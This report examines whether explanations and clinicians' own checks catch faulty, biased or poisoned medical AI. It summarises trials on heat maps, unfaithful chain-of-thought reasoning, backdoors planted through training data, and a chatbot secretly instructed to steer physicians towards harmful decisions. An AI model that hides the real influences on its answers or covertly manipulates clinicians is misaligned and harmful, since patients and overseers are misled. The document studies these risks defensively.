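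However, the penalties apply to the explanation and leave the dosing model unchanged. If the original explanation was a poor estimate of what the model did, the correction may have improved it. If it was accurate, the model really was lowering the dose for a bad reason, and the correction hid this from the doctor. The endocrinologists' ratings can't show which is true, because they measure whether the explanation agrees with doctors, not whether it matches the model. Testing this requires changing the two values in the patient's record and checking whether the recommended dose goes up or down.

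This method would be risky with a poisoned model. The penalties tend to replace odd reasons with sensible ones, and an odd reason is one of the few clues a doctor might get that the training data were bad.

### Heat maps and unknown shortcuts

For scans and photographs, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. One simple way to make the map is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

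A heat map shows which area of an image influenced a model's diagnosis, but not which feature in that area did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem this creates. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the model used that feature. But the same area might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which may appear more often with melanoma in the training images because doctors measure and mark the moles that worry them. In that case, she can't tell from the map whether the diagnosis is based on the mole itself.

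In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should show. In one experiment, a model sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development. The team pasted a hospital's initials onto the training images of all children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background.

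They then checked that each model had learned its shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many it then moved to the class linked to the shortcut. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% of the images moved. In the clean comparison models, fewer than 10% did. The team also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and tested three types of explanation: heat maps, a method that measures how much the output depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

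When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for and could see it in the image, heat maps and the concept method usually detected it. Background blur was harder to detect. Heat maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that clean models relied on a shortcut.

A user who doesn't know about the shortcut will mostly look at ordinary images, which don't contain it. Without the hospital initials in the image, the faulty model's heat map may look much like a clean model's. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and clean models on ordinary images, and none of the explanation methods could reliably tell the models apart. A backdoor presents the same difficulty, because its trigger is absent from almost every scan a doctor sees.

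The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them recognise a faulty model. With a warning, only the concept method helped, and only for visible shortcuts. The result may not carry over fully to hospitals, because doctors know far more about X-rays than these participants needed to know about dogs, although medical knowledge is little help in spotting a shortcut that has no medical meaning.

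*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this finding, arguing that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form that people can't easily see. If so, software that compares many explanations could find shortcuts that a person looking at one heat map would miss.

### How researchers exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

The best argument for explanations comes from an audit of models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported high accuracy for such models. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt some to find out what the models had learned.

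The auditors had reason to be suspicious before they looked at any explanation. Many of these models were trained on images of patients with COVID-19 from one source and patients without it from another. In the version of such a dataset that DeGrave and colleagues assembled, the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the typeface on the films, would predict the disease perfectly.

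They investigated in four steps:

1. They tested the models on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. The models had done well on held-out images from the original sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish ones.
2. They produced heat maps for many images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but often highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows and the edges of the image.
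3. They trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the appearance of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added and removed side markers and changed the borders.
4. They edited the images by hand. Pasting in a side marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping in the other type lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the odds.

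The editing step matters most because it shows that the markers changed the prediction. A heat map alone only suggests that they did, and Adebayo and colleagues found that this suggestion can be false.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models did no better on the outside images. The drop also remained when the researchers counted as positive only those Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, so it was not due to infected patients with normal lungs.

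Models trained on the Spanish images had the same problem when tested on the other dataset, even though their positive and negative images came from one region. A test at a second hospital may also miss some shortcuts. The models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and either could be linked to COVID-19 in both places. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. This conclusion is plausible but imprecise, because they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts.

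An auditor can therefore use explanations to form suspicions and then test them, because the auditor has thousands of images, knows where they came from, and can edit them and rerun the model. When Caruana and colleagues found the asthma error, they could similarly inspect the model's whole curve for each variable. A doctor with one patient sees only one heat map. If it highlights the lungs, the doctor cannot know that other heat maps highlight the side marker, or that the model's output would change if the marker changed.

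Reassuring heat maps don't prove that the data are sound. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a model by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying the image. The model's heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists had considered important, but further experiments still showed bias in the dataset.

Auditors can also test the dataset directly, without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each examine one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a program can distinguish positive images from negative ones better than chance, that property is a potential shortcut. The programs found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.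 Like the concept method, this one can only test properties that someone has thought of.

### Whether a language model's stated reasoning produced its answer

A language model can explain its advice in prose, which is easier to follow than a heat map. The explanation is faithful if its reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Because the model generates the explanation the same way as the rest of its text, it can write a good medical argument for a dose it arrived at in some other way.

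Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentions using it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

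Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to general knowledge and science questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for their successors.

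*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models accurately explain what influenced their answers, including answers to medical questions. The researchers changed one fact at a time, such as a symptom or a test result, to measure how much each affected the answer. They then compared these effects with the facts that the explanation presented as important. In some cases, the explanation was misleading about which evidence had influenced the model.

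A more recent trial with radiologists provides indirect evidence. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had GPT-4 diagnose 20 cases and explain its reasoning step by step. Some of its correct diagnoses came with incorrect explanations. Errors in the reasoning may have cancelled out by luck, or the model may have identified the condition first and then generated an argument for it.

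Bad training data are harder to detect in this way than a hint planted in the question, because the data do not appear in the question. A model normally has no record of which documents shaped its parameters, so even a model that reported every hint in a question could not report that its recommendation of a drug came from a false article.

An explanation can accurately reflect a model's reasoning and still contain a false claim. Suppose a model has learned from poisoned text that a drug is safe in kidney failure. It may include this claim in its explanation, reason correctly from it and recommend the full dose. A doctor who checks only the logic will find nothing wrong, so she also has to check the claim against an independent source.

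A hospital can test a model's stated reasons by changing the facts they refer to. If the stated reason for a reduced dose is kidney disease, a tester can remove the kidney disease from the record and rerun the model several times. If the dose stays the same, kidney disease was probably not the deciding reason, although another fact in the record might have produced the same reduction on its own. This test is practical before a system goes into use, but a doctor on a ward round can't do it for every prescription.

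### Clinicians shown a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from biased AI. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and recommended treatment.

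According to The Hospitalist, each clinician in the study worked through nine cases online, two without AI, six with it and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The AI cases included a standard model and models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also receive heat maps of the chest X-rays and 231 to receive none.

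The explanations should have made the bias obvious. For the model that relied on age, the heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were 73% accurate. The table applies the reported changes to that figure.

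| Model shown | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 76% | about 77% |
| Biased | about 62% | about 64% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions patients did not have.

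A possible reason is that clinicians didn't understand the heat maps. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Some may also have paid the maps little attention. In an eye-tracking experiment, intensive care doctors didn't look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. The heat-map trial used an online survey and its participants were younger than average, so the size of the effect might differ on a ward. But the faults in the maps were meant to be obvious, and subtler ones would probably be harder to notice.

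### Trials in which explanations helped

Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations and got more encouraging results. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave them the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's advice in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

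Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the team adjusted for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when the team used only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct in every format. But that comparison left out cases in which the advice could have made a larger difference, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

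Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 63% to 80% of the time and the step-by-step answer 30.4% of the time. Those who received a bare diagnosis, with no reasoning to inspect, resisted errors about as well, following wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time. The comparison between these last two formats is rough because GPT-4 made only four or five errors in each.

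The radiologists also seemed to pay little attention to whether the reasoning was right. When a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation was correct, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was also correct and 94.0% if it was not. This matters to hospitals worried about bad training data because doctors who overlook flawed reasons for a correct diagnosis may also overlook them for a wrong one.

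The insulin study is closer to treatment advice. He and colleagues had eight clinicians recommend doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with both the dose and its explanation. The researchers compared these recommendations with doses set by three specialists.

| Help given | Average difference from specialists' dose | Clinicians' confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
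| AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate with the explanation than when working alone, and the less experienced ones benefited most. However, their accuracy with the explanation was not statistically significantly higher than with the dose alone. Confidence rose at both steps. The order was always the same, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again, although at least a week passed between rounds.

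In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanation with a false one without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the facts and their contributions, so that a fact might appear with the wrong size or direction of effect, and had experts check that the result was medically implausible. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. They measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse dose. A poisoned model like the one in the first example would do the reverse and give a wrong dose with sensible reasons, which leaves a doctor less to object to. The study didn't test that combination.

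Explanations may also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. Chanda and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Their system named the features it had detected and outlined them on the image, which is less vague than a heat map. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, the explanations raised clinicians' confidence by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 73.2%, and agreement with the AI when it was wrong rose from 63% to 68%, but both changes could be due to chance.

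Most research has not tested what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit but included only cases in which the advice was correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of clinicians who used or assessed explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting errors. Explanations helped in two of these, made matters worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified.

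Both studies with good results used explanations designed to counter overreliance. One made the advice harder to accept without thought, and the other presented arguments for competing diagnoses.

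## What clinicians notice when a recommendation is wrong

Clinicians catch most recommendations that are wildly wrong, but they miss many that are plausibly wrong. In one experiment, intensive care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. In another, a chatbot secretly steered doctors towards harmful choices, and they made those choices about half the time. Almost none suspected they were being steered. In both cases researchers planted the errors, and no real patient received the resulting treatment. Only one experiment described here, on mental health emergencies, used a model that researchers had made faulty through its training data.

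### Unsafe doses on a simulated ward

At Imperial College London, Festor and colleagues tested 38 intensive care doctors in a training suite with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. After assessing a patient, the doctor chose hourly rates of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise both rates. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

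The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on old records but had not yet been shown to work on new patients. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and would have allowed about 13. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, assuming that a senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose. But the doctors had asked for senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, and in 36% of cases after safe advice, so a request for help is weak evidence that a doctor had spotted an error. The 29% for safe advice excludes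 these requests, so the fair comparison is with 83%.

Festor and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. One would have sharply raised the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers concede that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, gives an idea of how extreme the unsafe doses were. It covers the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data. Before they saw any advice, these doctors' noradrenaline doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.04 mcg/kg/min. Their final doses differed from the unsafe advice by 0.30 mcg/kg/min, more than seven times as much. For fluid, the gap from the unsafe advice was 155 ml an hour,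 less than the doctors' average difference from their own mean (217 ml an hour). An error in the fluid rate alone might have looked like an ordinary difference of opinion.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe. Their gaze rested on it 962 times on average in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, and almost all of the difference came from looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That difference could be chance, but 19 doctors were too few to rule out a real increase. The doctors also didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. This fits doctors comparing the recommended dose with their own and rejecting it without studying the reasons, although eye movements can't prove what they were thinking.

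### How far advice moves a dose

A doctor can reject a recommendation and still drift towards it. Both papers measure this drift with a formula from earlier research on how people use advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

The result is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. The table gives two invented examples for noradrenaline, in mcg/kg/min.

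| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's initial dose | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Advised dose | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Doctor's final dose | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Change in dose | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Influence | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The doctor moves a fifth of the way towards the advice in both cases, but the unsafe advice changes her dose eight times as much. The changes in the table are the averages Festor and colleagues found for noradrenaline. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. They suggest that unsafe advice had less effect because it was so far from normal practice. The average change in fluids was 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice and 80 ml an hour after safe advice, which supports this explanation, but their noradrenaline results don't.

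A doctor who correctly rejects a recommendation for an extreme dose may still give more of the drug than she had planned. The doctors most affected by unsafe advice tended to ask for help from senior colleagues, who might have corrected some of these doses on a real ward.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) reports a much worse result. The study recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases with help from a conversational model.

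Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer the physician towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful. With the harmful instructions, the share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the share of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. The other decisions were neither correct nor the harmful choice the model was promoting. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

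When the model was working against them, 190 of the physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 when it was helping. Of those 190, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. The other 49 did report something unusual, so noticing a problem did not reliably prevent harm. Two physicians said they suspected steering or manipulation.

The 2% comes from physicians who received correct advice from the AI. Without any AI, they would probably have made more harmful decisions, so the 47-percentage-point gap combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

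The model's behaviour also came from its prompt rather than from poisoned training data. Physicians saw only its text, so they would be no better at recognising the same text from a poisoned model. But the experiment can't show that poisoning would produce such skilful steering. The prompt gave the model a target for each decision, and the model could fit its arguments to the physician's replies. The backdoors in the experiments on medical language models did simpler things, such as naming an antidepressant after a set phrase. A model that has only learned a false claim about a drug has no target to steer towards. It may repeat the claim in one answer and contradict it in the next, and an alert doctor could notice the inconsistency.

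The 49% figure is therefore better evidence of what a skilled manipulator could achieve than of what a typical poisoned model would do. It applies most directly to products in which a supplier or intruder has hidden instructions.

### Planted errors without persuasion

A language model can mislead doctors without any such strategy. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial of automation bias among doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of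 the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some erroneous advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That average includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases in which they appeared, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. As in the steering experiment, part of the loss may come from doctors missing the help that sound advice would have given them.

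Doctors may rely less on AI in routine work than in a timed test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The paper overstates this result when it calls it compelling evidence against direct copying, since the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The trial also did not test how doctors respond to wrong advice.

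### Why the Imperial doctors did better

The Imperial and neurocritical care experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between their results to any single cause, but the size of the error probably matters most. A noradrenaline dose several times the usual one looks wrong to anyone who prescribes the drug, but a harmful choice between two everyday treatments may look wrong only to someone who has worked through the case independently.

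A model also has more ways to influence a doctor in a conversation than through a single number on a screen. It can stress one finding early on, play down another, and make a later decision seem to follow from earlier ones. But argument alone doesn't explain the result. At Imperial, each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. The nurse was defending an extreme dose with fixed lines after the doctor had reached a decision, while the chatbot could adapt its arguments and took part while the physician was still deciding.

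The Imperial doctors had each chosen a dose minutes before seeing the advice, so they also had a clear standard to compare it with. Someone who asks an AI what to do before forming a view can compare the answer only with general knowledge.

### How much experience protects

Experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

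| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. A single suggestion, without any conversation, was enough to have this large effect. At Imperial, senior doctors did not stop significantly more unsafe advice than junior doctors, but the junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the senior doctors. This partly makes up for their inexperience if a senior colleague is available.

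*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger protection against wrong advice. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Its wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall against the AI's errors.

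But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in her accuracy. Members of the public did an easier task, distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles, and were right about 70% of the time on their own. Their accuracy could fall further, and it dropped by 15 to 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

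Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to the AI more often than physicians did. They classed people as deferential if they got some cases right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI and had an accuracy of 11.5% would get all of these wrong about 74% of the time, so people can be classed as deferential only because they find the task hard. The students may just have known less dermatology.

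### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who chooses a dose before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two. Xu and colleagues recommend this order, and they tested it by randomly assigning people to see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first and was explained in prose. However, this result relies on the same doubtful measure, and final accuracy was about the same in either order. Columbia DBMI overstates the finding when it writes that the timing can decide whether a clinician catches an error or follows it.

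Deciding first may also reduce the benefit of AI advice when that advice is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that was usually right. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, the score was 75%. For the final diagnosis and the next steps, the group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. A clinician who decides first may therefore give up a little of the benefit of good advice in return for a better chance of recognising bad advice.

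In the same trial, the AI tended to agree with clinicians who entered their own answers first, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Clinicians who want an independent second opinion would therefore do better to record their own answers where the AI can't read them.

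Doctors may change their answers even after writing them down. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, answered four questions, then consulted GPT-4. The actor was a White man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the other half. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second. The advice was mostly sound, so the physicians were right to change their minds, but the study did not test whether they would have resisted unsound advice.

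### Flags in place of instructions

The wording of advice can also change how much doctors rely on it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a model biased by its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences that made it much more likely to recommend calling the police for Black or Muslim men. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight summaries of crisis-line calls, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and randomly varied the man's race and religion. Participants were to call the police if they thought he might become violent, and otherwise to send medical help.

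Without AI, clinicians showed no significant bias. When they received a direct recommendation from the biased model ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a White man. If they called the police for 30% of White men, they would call for about 40% of Black men in the same situations. The odds were 1.49 times as high for a man described as Muslim as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. The biased recommendations influenced clinicians about as much as they influenced other people.

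Another group of clinicians saw only flags for risk of violence from the same biased model, and the flags left the decision open. This group showed no significant racial or religious bias. The uncertainty ranges for the race odds ratios overlap (1.06 to 2.25 with instructions, 0.76 to 1.65 with flags), so this comparison alone is not conclusive. Adam and colleagues have stronger evidence on how often people followed the model. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when they received an instruction to do so from the biased model, but a flag from the same model had no significant effect.

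Clinicians also follow good advice less often when it comes as a flag rather than an instruction. An instruction from an unbiased model multiplied their odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57. A dosing program could make a similar trade by displaying the predicted blood level at the current dose and leaving the new dose to the doctor. A false prediction could still mislead her, but she would have to choose the new dose herself before the error affected the patient.

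A warning about a particular answer may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The traffic light would catch a falsehood learned from poisoned data only if the other models hadn't learned it too, and they may have if they trained on the same web pages.

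### What a clinician can check with one patient

These results suggest some checks a doctor can make without knowing anything about the training data, though none of the experiments tested these checks together.

1. Write down a dose, or the range she would accept, before opening the advice.
2. Check the patient's details that the software used, such as weight, kidney function, recent blood levels and other drugs. This catches a wrong entry.
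3. Compare the recommended dose with the previous one as well as with the usual range in the hospital's guideline or a drug reference.
4. If a chatbot's answer is surprising, ask again in a new conversation without stating an opinion. A different answer is a reason for caution. The same answer proves little, because a falsehood learned in training can come back every time.
5. Ask a colleague what dose they would give before telling them what the AI recommended.

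A clinician who rejects an extreme recommendation should compare her final dose with the one she wrote down before seeing it. If the final dose is closer to the recommendation, she needs a medical reason for the change. Pharmacist review and automatic dose limits can catch some errors she misses.

Sometimes the patient's response reveals the mistake. A wrong dose of tacrolimus, for example, should show in the next blood level. In sepsis, however, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was right.

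No check on one patient can reveal a modest bias against a group. Suppose a model recommends 10% less of a drug for one group of patients, while doses for comparable patients vary for good medical reasons, with a standard deviation of about 20%. A dose that is 10% low will look normal. Someone would have to compare about 63 patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A doctor may take months to see that many similar patients and is unlikely to remember what the software recommended for each. Participants in the crisis line experiment had the same difficulty. Each read only eight summaries, and any one recommendation to call the police might have been reasonable.

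### When the error matches customary practice

All of these checks rely on the advice differing from something else, usually the doctor's own judgement. If a model has learned from a hospital's records to under-treat some patients, the hospital's doctors probably share the habit. A doctor who writes down her dose first will find that the AI's advice matches it, and a colleague from the same hospital will probably agree too. Because the advised dose equals the initial dose, the denominator in the influence formula is zero and the formula gives no result. The advice may still make the doctor more certain. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, about 96% of clinicians said that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

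The chest pain study by Goh, Bunning and colleagues shows how easily such an error could occur. The correct response to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians chose it at first, while 62% preferred low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, and many physicians corrected their answers. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. That answer would have matched the mistake most of the physicians had already made. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the model.

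If a model corrected a harmful custom, doctors who followed the custom might reject its advice because it would look wrong to them. The doctors at Imperial stopped 29% of even the safe recommendations. Rejecting advice that looks wrong protects patients from extreme doses, but it can also block better doses.

Faulty instruments can create the same false agreement. When a pulse oximeter reads too high, the output of software that uses the reading will tend to match the judgment of a doctor who trusts the oximeter. She then has even less reason to order the blood test that would expose the error.

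## What a hospital can find out about the training data

When a model's mistakes match a hospital's own habits, its doctors are unlikely to notice them by reviewing individual recommendations. The hospital then has to examine the training data, or whatever the supplier will disclose about it. The evidence on such checks consists of laws, voluntary recommendations and audits of research datasets, and it includes no case of a hospital discovering a poisoned model by reading its documentation.

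A buyer would need to know:

- which hospitals, devices or websites the data came from
- what period they cover, since a model may have learned from a target range or laboratory method that the hospital no longer uses
- which patients they include and whom the developers left out
- how each record got its label, and whether the label is a proxy, such as cost in place of illness
- what the developers changed afterwards, such as filling gaps or copying rare cases
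- who could write to the data at each stage.

Write access matters most for deliberate poisoning, and none of the disclosure rules described below obliges a supplier to reveal it to a hospital.

The table shows what a hospital can realistically expect to learn.

| | Model built on the hospital's own records | Vendor's product | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and dates | Full detail | A summary, if the contract requires one | Broad categories and a cut-off date |
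| Patient groups | Exact counts | Counts, if the vendor agrees | Mostly unknowable |
| Labels | Staff can check a sample against the charts | The vendor's description | Little about the sample answers or the people who rated them |
| Later changes | Cleaning scripts and old versions, if staff kept them | Release notes | A version name |
| Who could write to the data | User accounts and logs | Seldom more than a general assurance | Anyone who could publish a web page |

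Even the first column has gaps, because a hospital that builds its own model often starts from someone else's. Goh and colleagues say that developers who tune a model on a hospital's notes should document which systems the notes came from and what periods they cover. They also want suppliers of open models to give a verifiable account of where the base model came from and what anyone has changed since. They want the hospital's IT security staff to check both accounts, and they compare this with drug makers' duty to disclose where their ingredients come from.

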